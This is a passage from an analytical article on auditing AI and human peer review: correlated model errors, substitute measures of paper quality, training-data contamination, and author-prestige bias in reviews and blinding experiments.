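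The spread of reviewers' scores did fall by about a fifth in both groups, but reviewers, including the openers, converged on the average of the initial scores. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that reviewers who have already written a report may be anchored to their own opinion. If so, the result supports having reviewers write independently, but we can infer little from it about reviewers who read a colleague's report first.

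Convergence can also be misleading when reviewers aren't herding. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion raised agreement within each pair but not between pairs, which suggests that the pairs settled on a common answer without getting closer to the right one. The eight models in Yuxiang Wei's test did much the same when they read each other's reviews.

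### How alike AI reviews are

Writing reviews independently can't remove errors that reviewers already share. AI reviewers that run separately can't influence one another, but they may have learned from much of the same text and often work from the same prompt.

Baumann and colleagues measured how similar AI reviewers' reports are by turning each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content and wording close together. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 papers from ICLR 2026. AI reports on the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.81 for human reports. The gap was wider when they compared only the weaknesses and questions.

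AI reports on different papers were also more alike than human reports, with an average similarity of 0.65 for GPT-5.1 and 0.47 for people. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22% of papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. Among the 75,800 real ICLR 2026 reports, those that a detector classed as fully AI-written were only slightly more alike than the rest (0.49 against 0.47).

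These figures are weak evidence of shared errors. Embeddings capture style as well as substance, and both models in the 60-paper test followed the same prompt, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. Their score correlations are more suggestive. AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at 0.15 with human scores, so the agreement between models seems to come partly from things that human reviewers don't notice or don't care about. That agreement could reflect real insights or shared mistakes.

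Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the individual criticisms in human and AI reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers split the reports into single points and used a model, checked against hand-labelled examples, to decide which points matched. When they paired each point in one AI report with each point in another AI report, 20.9% of the pairs matched. The figure was 3.4% for two human reports and 5.1% for a human and an AI report.

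The sixfold gap between AI and human pairs is partly due to the length of the reports. The AI reports contained about four points each, and the human ones typically seven or more. Two identical lists of four points match on 4 of 16 possible pairings (25%), while two identical lists of eight match on only 8 of 64 (12.5%). Adjusting for length roughly halves the gap.

One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of a human reviewer's points, and three together raised 46.3%. Three independent reviewers with the same individual rate would have raised 61%, and two would have raised 47%. By this measure, the three AI reviewers covered about as much as two independent ones, although some of the shortfall may arise because some points are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody.

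Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer therefore reduces a panel's diversity only slightly, while replacing all of them reduces it much more. The loss reflects redundancy rather than error, since most of the AI reviewers' points were correct.

### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Tests with an answer key can separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

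Some of this agreement is probably benign, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared error. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, which is worrying because a conference that picks the best model from each company may get less variety than it expects.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models like them could never raise that number above 2.6.

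The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Questions that anyone would find hard explain some of the shortfall, but apparently not much of it. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

A larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that the votes of 32 models carried about as much information as two independent votes on the same kinds of question. Classifying sentences is a much smaller task than reviewing a paper, so these numbers may not apply exactly to peer review.

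### Whether mixing models helps

Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors, but the size of the effect varies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product data, found that errors correlated at 0.53 between judges built on the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models and found a smaller difference, 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them, and almost no difference on a harder set of questions.

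Using models from different companies sometimes brings no benefit. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, and the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. An auditor should therefore measure how much two models' errors differ rather than infer it from the models' names.

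Li and colleagues made panels of models more diverse and found modest gains in accuracy. They started with the five or seven most accurate models, then replaced one or two whose errors overlapped with the others'. The replacements were individually weaker, but the new panels were up to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

The way a conference combines its AI reviews may matter more than which models it picks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

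A review has an advantage over an exam answer, because an area chair can check a specific criticism even if only one reviewer raises it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71. Pooling the findings of all the GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised the total to 91, whereas running the same model three times found no additional errors.

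Mixing models clearly helped here, though the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from using models from different companies. The models also tended to miss the same errors. Going by their individual success rates, independent models would together have missed fewer than one of the 100 errors, but these missed nine. Two independent reviewers as good as the best model would have done about as well, finding about 92. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a pooled list includes those from every model.

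Repeated runs can help. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), pooling up to six reports from one AI review system kept improving its detection of contradictions in papers, and the second report usually brought the largest gain. But increasing randomness may not be enough. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which used models to estimate human opinions, found that raising the temperature made little difference to accuracy, while mixing model families consistently reduced error, especially among large models.

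Even a correctly measured *r* can understate how often all reviewers miss the same error. In Chen's larger test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise correlations. An auditor should therefore also count the errors that every reviewer missed.

### Human reviewers share errors too

Human reviewers aren't independent either. People in the same field read the same textbooks, train under the same few supervisors and follow the same fashions. If a generation of researchers considers a weak statistical test acceptable, three reviewers from that generation will probably all accept it.

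In Kohli's data, ten human answers per question were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. As a rough comparison, a panel of three people would be worth 2.3 to 2.6 independent answers, and a panel of three models 1.7 to 1.8. This comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave. If most people made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

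Human reviewers in the *Nature* study rarely made the same criticism, which suggests that they noticed different things. But measuring the overlap between reports also can't reveal a fault that none of the reviewers mentioned. A fair test would give human and AI panels the same papers with the same known faults.

Baumann and colleagues reply that human errors are spread among people with different expertise and partly cancel out, while a model's errors recur wherever it is used. This seems right for a single conference. A reviewer who unreasonably dislikes theory harms the few papers they review, but the same dislike in AAAI-26's AI reviewer would have affected reports on 22,977 papers. The argument is less convincing for a prejudice that a whole field shares, because no choice of reviewers from that field would cancel it. An AI reviewer trained on the field's papers may well have learned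 the same prejudice, in which case adding it to the panel wouldn't help.

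## Whether reviews pick out the better papers

Reviewers could agree with one another, share few mistakes and still prefer the weaker papers. Nobody has a list of the better papers to check their choices against, so researchers use substitutes, each with its own flaw.

### Substitutes for the right answer

Human review scores are the easiest substitute to get, because ICLR publishes them for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. But they contain the same failings that an audit looks for, an objection Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University raised at *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, a tutorial by Khuong, Guyon and colleagues (2025). The written reports are also incomplete. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) sorted their criticisms into 23 categories and found that all of a paper's human reviewers together covered about nine on average. An AI reviewer graded against these reports can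 therefore lose marks for valid points in the categories the humans missed.

Final decisions also reflect the authors' replies, the discussion and the area chair's judgement. The main problem with these decisions is how much they depend on luck, since each of the two NeurIPS committees would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Later citations reflect the judgment of many more readers than the original reviewers, and those readers have had years to find out whether a paper was useful. However, citations measure attention, and a useful dataset can be cited more than a deep theorem. Acceptance also brings a paper attention, so citations aren't independent of the decision they are supposed to check.

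Replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result holds, comes closest to testing whether a paper is true. But it is too expensive for most papers, and a trivial result can replicate. Specialists who re-read a paper have more time than a reviewer does, but they share their field's tastes, and if the paper is older, they may already know how it turned out.

The choice of substitute for paper quality can change which AI reviewer looks best. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* ranked five ways of using a model separately by their agreement with human scores, citations and ICLR decisions, and got three different orders.

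### What became of the NeurIPS 2014 papers

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the submissions' citation counts. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680 of them, 427 in other journals or conferences and the rest only as preprints or other online copies. Among these, the correlation was 0.22, and the most cited paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

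Part of this contrast arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores than rejected ones, which lowers the correlation. If scores followed a bell curve and the conference took the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones, with no change in the reviewers' skill. The remaining gap between 0.15 and 0.05 could be chance. It is safer to conclude that scores predicted citations weakly in both groups and were of little use for ranking the accepted papers.

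Cortes and Lawrence analysed accepted and rejected papers separately because pooling them makes the correlation look misleadingly strong. Accepted papers appeared earlier and got a boost from being presented at NeurIPS, so the pooled correlation partly reflects attention that acceptance helped to create, rather than reviewers' ability to predict it.

Reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, higher than the quality score's. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and makes a paper easier to build on.

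### What leading medical journals rejected

Medical journals show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*, three leading journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published somewhere. Manuscripts with better reviews later received more citations, and those that editors rejected without review received fewer than those sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

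This is poor evidence that editors are prejudiced against outstanding work, though it gives no sign that they can recognise it either. The journals published only 62 of the manuscripts, and if they had drawn those 62 by lot, there would still have been about a one in three chance of missing all 14. About three-quarters of all the manuscripts were also rejected without review at least once.

In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Theodora Bloom (2014), executive editor of *The BMJ*, replied that its editors look for work that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership, not for papers that will be cited. Bloom also separates two tasks that people tend to confuse: assessing whether researchers did the work properly and whether it supports their conclusions, and selecting the most interesting or important work. Citations are a reasonable check on selection but a poor one on technical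 assessment. Replication, or errors planted by an auditor, would test technical assessment better.

### Predicting decisions

Recent models can distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones fairly well. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a commercial system that scores manuscripts from 0 to 100. Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, but pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before comparing any score with an outcome. On 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them rejected, AIPR's scores separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUROC of 0.82 and correlated at 0.52 with the average human rating. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring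 fifth.

These results probably overstate the system's performance. Orals, the papers that a conference picks for talks, made up a third of the accepted papers in the sample but only about 4% of those at ICLR 2026. Orals are usually the strongest papers, so having more of them makes the two groups easier to separate.

AIPR's engineering added little to its ability to predict decisions. On 100 of the papers, its full procedure using GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for a one-paragraph request to the same model, and the difference could be chance. The full procedure gave steadier scores, though. When AIPR gave a high score to a paper that ICLR had rejected, the paper often looked competent but contributed little, or had a defect that someone could find only by running an experiment or working through a proof again.

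Models seem worse at telling good papers from very good ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics, split equally among orals, posters (ordinary acceptances) and rejections. The table gives the median scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
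| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers above rejected ones, but none reliably scored orals above posters. The comparison with human reviewers is unfair to the models, because area chairs had read the human scores before making their decisions. An average of several people's scores can also reflect finer differences than the score from one run of a model. The reported test statistics fit a sample of about 150 papers better than one of 300, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference between orals and posters.

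Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained small models to predict past decisions from anonymised papers without their reviews. On a test set of ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected, their best model was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the best general-purpose model. They estimate from the NeurIPS committee experiments that even an ideal predictor would be right only about 80% of the time, because the decisions are partly luck. Every model performed close to chance on papers with middling human scores.

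A 68% success rate is less impressive given that the simplest baseline, a formula using only surface features such as a paper's length and how often it refers to its figures, reached 61%. A model trained on images that each shrank all of a paper's pages into one picture reached 66%, though only about 30% of the text was recoverable from them. Length and polish may be signs of careful work, but a model can evidently predict much of a decision without following the paper's argument.

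Real conferences also reject more papers than they accept. Konan and colleagues calculate that at ICLR's actual acceptance rate, 82% of the model's rejections would be right, but only 47% of its acceptances would be. A conference could use such predictions to decide which papers need a second look, but it would be reckless to accept papers based on them.

### Predicting citations

On ICLR 2025 papers, PaperScorer's predictions and the human scores each correlated with later citations at about 0.25. Konan and colleagues call this result preliminary because it comes from one small sample in one year. PaperScorer's correlation may also partly reflect the extra citations that acceptance brings, since they trained the model to predict acceptance.

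Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether people or models do better. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), the correlation with citations after five years was 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, human scores reached a correlation of 0.57 on 126 papers, and the best AI method reached 0.38. That human figure is far above anything Cortes and Lawrence found, probably because the sample mixed likely acceptances with likely rejections.

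### Does matching human scores make an AI reviewer sound?

Much of the case for AI reviewers rests on an argument like this:

1. Human scores are the best available standard for judging papers.
2. The AI reviewer's scores match human scores.
3. So the AI reviewer is sound.

The first premise is only partly true, because human scores help somewhat in weeding out weak papers but much less in ranking strong ones. A paper with a known error is a better standard for testing reviews of technical soundness than any number of opinions. Shah recommends testing AI reviewers directly against the aims of peer review, which are to ensure that published work is rigorous and to select the more interesting or better research.

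Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a match. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were closer than a human reviewer's to the average score of a paper's other reviewers, with a mean error of 0.118 against the human's 0.165 on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But a reviewer can do well on this measure by always giving middling scores, which are rarely far from an average. The same model's AUROC for predicting ICLR's decisions was a modest 0.71.

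How closely AI scores match human scores can also depend on which papers the researchers choose. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, read the text of the same papers and scored every group between 7.0 and 7.2. If the researchers had tested only the clear acceptances, the models would have seemed to match the human reviewers closely.

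Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose an AI reviewer's scores correlate with human scores at *a*, and human scores correlate with citations at *b*. The correlation between the AI reviewer's scores and citations can then be anything within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With AIPR's 0.52 for *a* and the 0.25 from ICLR 2025 for *b*, the range is −0.70 to 0.96. The extremes are implausible, but they show that agreement with people guarantees little when people are themselves a weak guide.

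A model's scores can predict citations without closely matching human scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* tested a method in which the model scores five papers together. Its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with human scores and 0.38 with citations. The correlation with citations was still 0.30 after adjusting for the human scores, so the model's scores seem to reflect something that the reviewers missed.

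### Tuning an AI reviewer to human scores

The argument is weakest when developers have tuned the AI reviewer to match people, as Bianchi and colleagues did for Agents4Science using past ICLR scores. Such tuning can reward the AI for sharing people's prejudices as readily as their good judgement.

Suppose that average human scores are the sum of three unrelated parts: real quality, with a variance of 1; a shared liking for long papers, with a variance of 0.5; and random noise, with a variance of 0.5. An AI reviewer that measured quality perfectly and ignored length would have a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores. If it also shared the liking for long papers, the correlation would be 0.87. Organisers who tuned for correlation would therefore choose the second reviewer, although it is the worse judge of quality.

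Nobody knows whether this happened at Agents4Science, because the organisers had no standard other than the human record. An auditor could find out by comparing the models' scores under the first and final instructions on papers that differ only in length or another feature that should not affect the score.

Tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will copy people's good habits either. One Agents4Science review by Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert found the experiments incomplete and suspected that the authors might have reported only the favourable results.

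### Papers the model has already seen

Another weakness of tests on past papers is that the papers may have been in the model's training data. ICLR posts its submissions, reviews and decisions online, so that data can include both a paper and its outcome. It can also include years of later work that treats the paper as a classic. A model that recalls any of this may seem to judge papers well without assessing this one. Hiding the authors' names doesn't solve the problem, since Guo found that recent models can identify who wrote already decided papers from the titles alone.

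In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), five models rated papers from ICLR 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings matched the conference's decisions best, but it was also the only model whose training data extended well past the conference. It may have reproduced outcomes from its training data rather than judged the papers better. The same problem may affect the five-year citation result for gpt-oss-120b, because those papers had been public for years before the model existed.

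Having seen a paper before doesn't always help a model predict the decision. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognised many of their test papers, but it predicted decisions equally well for the ones it didn't recognise. When it claimed to remember a decision, it was no more accurate than chance once they allowed for its tendency to answer "accept".

Failures are easier to trust than successes here, because a model can succeed by remembering the reviewers' verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models approved too many unsound research proposals drawn from ICLR submissions. Exposure to the reviews probably doesn't explain this failure, since it should have helped the models catch these proposals.

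The best protection is to use submissions newer than the model's training data. GPT-5.4's data ends in August 2025 and ICLR released its 2026 decisions in January 2026, so the model could not have learned the outcomes in the AIPR study. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez also chose models whose training ended before ICLR 2026 submissions opened, and they turned off web search. Some risk remains because authors may have posted a preprint months before submitting. Georgantas excluded papers the system flagged as likely to have a public version.

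Using new submissions solves the problem for decisions but not for citations, because a paper too new for the model to have seen is also too new to have been cited. An auditor could record the model's scores now and compare them with citations in five years, but by then the conference would probably have replaced the model many times.

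## Bias about authors and the effect of blinding

A model that recognises a paper may also be able to identify its authors. Human reviewers often know who wrote a paper too, and critics have long suspected them of going easier on well-known authors. Double-blind review is supposed to prevent this.

### Bias and reasonable inference

Reviewers show identity bias when they judge the same paper differently depending on who its authors are, or appear to be. The authors' fame, university, gender or nationality could all cause it.

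Some of these differences may be reasonable. A reviewer can rarely rerun an experiment, so a laboratory's record of careful work is some evidence that it was careful this time. Suppose a group of authors writes papers with an average quality of *m*, and a reviewer's reading of one of them suggests a quality of *s*. If a fraction *w* of the variation in such readings reflects real quality, the most accurate estimate is

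*ws* + (1 − *w*)*m*

Two papers that read equally well then get different estimates if their authors' groups have different averages. Suppose famous authors' papers are one point better on average. If *w* is 0.5, roughly what Cortes and Lawrence's figures imply for a single NeurIPS reviewer, the famous author's paper should get half a point more. The name should count less when the reviewer can check the paper more thoroughly, and not at all when *w* is 1.

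There are good reasons to forbid even accurate inferences of this kind. An unknown author would need a better paper to get the same score as a famous one, and each acceptance would improve the famous author's record for later submissions. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect. A double-blind conference has already decided that reviewers should judge only the paper, so an auditor there can treat any effect of the authors' names as a fault.

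The most direct way to measure that effect is a paired-version test, in which the auditor makes two versions of a paper that differ in a single feature, such as the name on the title page, and compares the reviews. A human reviewer would notice a second copy, so different people have to read each version, and the test needs many of them to average out their ordinary disagreements. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, add that swapping names on real submissions is awkward because the authors have to consent and reviewers may still guess the real names.

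### Published articles, submitted again

The most notorious study of this kind, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982), tested only one version of each paper. Peters and Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal. They replaced the names and universities with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to its original journal 18 to 32 months after publication.

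Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, so nine articles went through review. The journals rejected eight of them, and 16 of the 18 reviewers recommended rejection, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

Reviewers disagree so much that the articles might have been rejected on resubmission even under their original authors' names. The result therefore doesn't prove, as many people concluded, that the authors' status had got the articles published. These journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had chosen at random, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine articles 44% of the time. If their decisions were as consistent as those of the average pair of journal reviewers, with a kappa of 0.17, each article would have had a 66% chance of rejection, and at least eight rejections would occur 14% of the time. At the consistency of the NeurIPS committees, which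 rejected about half of each other's accepted papers, this would occur only 2% of the time.

So the result is surprising only if psychology journals in 1982 were about as consistent as NeurIPS, and nobody knows whether they were. Peters and Ceci needed to resubmit a second set of papers under the original names, but reviewers would probably have recognised those.

### Randomised trials of blinding

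Two larger experiments used real author names and varied whether reviewers could see them. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s to single-blind or double-blind review, and published the results in 1991. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) summarises her findings. Authors at top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. Authors at mid-tier institutions, foreign authors and authors outside universities did better when reviewers could see their names. Women did slightly better under double-blind review, but the difference could be due to chance.

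These results don't fit a simple bias towards prestige. With such a bias, hiding the names should have hurt authors at the top institutions most.

Tomkins and colleagues found a clearer pattern at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, showed the authors' names to only one group, and gave each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. A factor of 2.10 would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to 41%. For papers with a female author the factor was 0.78. That result could be due to chance, but pooling it with earlier experiments showed a statistically significant disadvantage.

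Seeing authors' names also led reviewers to bid to review 22% fewer papers and to favour those from top universities and companies.

Stelmakh and colleagues showed that the analysis Tomkins and colleagues used can find bias where none exists. The analysis adjusted for differences in quality using the average score from each paper's two double-blind reviewers. But those reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38, so the average was a poor measure of quality.

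For example, suppose that papers from top universities really are better on average, and that double-blind reviewers give one of them the same middling score as a paper from elsewhere. The top-university paper is then more likely to be a good paper that they underrated. A single-blind reviewer who ignored the names would tend to prefer it, and the analysis would count that as bias. In simulations without any bias, a test designed to give false alarms at most 5% of the time could give them 50% of the time or more. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that the test could not establish that the WSDM reviewers were biased, not that the reviewers were unbiased.

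Most other studies found similar results. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* describes a field experiment on 530 conference submissions in which single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* describes a randomised trial by the British Ecological Society that also found less bias when journals hid authors' identities. But *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* found little sign of such bias in reviews of abstracts.

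### The laureate and the novice

The strongest human evidence comes from a true paired-version test, in which every reviewer reads the same paper, so there is no need to measure its quality. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, wrote a finance paper together. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper for a journal and received 534 reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the paper, some only Inoua's and some neither. They knew they were in a study of peer review, but not what it was testing.

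The table gives the recommendations of the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so an author's name could not have affected who agreed to review.

| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Smith's name helped the paper more than Inoua's hurt it, compared with the anonymous version. Reasonable inference might explain some of the gap, since a laureate's record is evidence about whether to trust a theory that is hard to check. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher ratings to the paper's organisation, figures and tables. They could judge these directly, so the author's record should hardly have mattered. Huber and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything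 connected with it.

When the invitation named the author, 39% of those who replied agreed to review the paper under Smith's name and 29% agreed to review it under Inoua's. Reviewers who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's judged it less harshly than those who discovered the name later. As a result, Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, although Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the usual effect of a well-known name is probably smaller.

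### Does hiding the names help?

If authors' names carry useful information, hiding them should make decisions worse. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) looked for this effect at ICLR, which switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. After the switch, scores fell for papers in the top third by author citations and did not change significantly for the rest. Acceptance rates barely changed in any third, probably because most of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted anyway.

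Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 received fewer citations over two years than those it rejected in 2017, which suggests that hiding authors' names made rejections more accurate. But the comparison isn't randomised, so the two years may have differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that double-blind reviewers may have been harsher on unusual work, which tends to collect citations slowly.

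Reviewers of the same paper also disagreed more after the switch. Some of their earlier agreement had probably come from knowing the same names.

Reviewers could also have identified authors despite the blinding. Around 45% of the ICLR 2018 papers were online before the decision, and even without a search, a paper's topic and citations can reveal who wrote it. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40 to 50% of the time. The rate was 80% for authors with at least 100 earlier publications, so the authors who would gain most from being recognised are also the hardest to anonymise.

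Human reviewers may do worse than the software, since few would go to so much trouble. In Peters and Ceci's study, most reviewers and editors failed to recognise articles that their own journals had published in the previous three years.

### Prestigious affiliations in AI reviews

Paired-version tests of AI reviewers seem to conflict. Two found that they favour prestigious institutions, and a third found no such effect.

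*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. It attributed each paper to 40 invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities nearby, and repeated every combination 50 times. Using separate prompts for an editor and a reviewer, the study collected 402,500 responses. Attributing a paper to a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality scores by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, and raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%.

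Gender and race had average effects of 0.3% or less on quality scores. But the rejection rate for women minus the rate for men was 1.6 percentage points higher among authors at the less prestigious universities than among those at Harvard and Stanford.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models, most of them small, on 252 ICLR 2025 papers. They gave each paper one invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked institutions, and counted how often each kind of institution got the higher rating. All nine models favoured the highly ranked group. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. For papers that ICLR had accepted, it gave the higher rating to the version from the highly ranked institution in 25% of comparisons and to the other version in 7%, and rated the two equally in 67%.

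Some of the models cited affiliations in their explanations. One wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign," and another inferred limited resources from a University of Lagos address. The models also tended to rate an author with 100 top publications higher than one with none, and a senior researcher higher than an undergraduate.

The third study, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large review 165 ICLR 2026 submissions with no affiliation, a prestigious one or an obscure one. It reported no effect of affiliation on scores or on how many planted errors the models found. Qwen's average score was 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with an obscure one, and Pixtral's averages were 7.13 and 7.08.

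The disagreement mostly disappears when the results are on the same scale. The last row of the table shows roughly how many points a prestigious affiliation adds on a ten-point scale. The figure for *Justice in Judgment* is based on the assumption that every higher rating was higher by exactly one point.

| | Howell and colleagues | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* |
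|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o-mini | Nine, mostly small | Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral-Large |
| Papers | 10, all published | 252, half rejected | 165, accepted and rejected |
| Less prestigious institutions | Real | Real | Invented |
| Advantage of prestige | Up to 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.06 |

All three found small average advantages. The first two called the advantage a bias, partly because they had enough repeated reviews or comparisons to rule out chance. The third found a gap of about the same size and dismissed it, perhaps rightly, since a gap that small could be noise.

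Differences in design probably matter too, since a model may have learned to associate a real university with weak research but cannot have learned anything about an invented one. Qwen and Pixtral also barely distinguished good papers from bad ones when given only the text, so their insensitivity to prestige is not much of a strength.

Even a small average advantage can matter for papers near the cut-off. In a simulated conference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues added affiliations to papers that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had accepted when no affiliation was shown. The model then rejected 17% of them when the affiliation was a lower-ranked institution and 10% when it was a highly ranked one.

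The same study also looked for preferences that don't appear in the printed scores. A model that gives a 60% chance to a score of 6 and a 40% chance to a 7 will usually print a 6, but its average is 6.4. On printed scores, Ministral 8B treated the two kinds of institution equally in 94% of comparisons for accepted papers. On these averages, the highly ranked institution scored higher in 69% and lower in 27%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this hidden bias. The preference is consistent, but these percentages are a poor measure of its strength because they count even a difference of 0.01.

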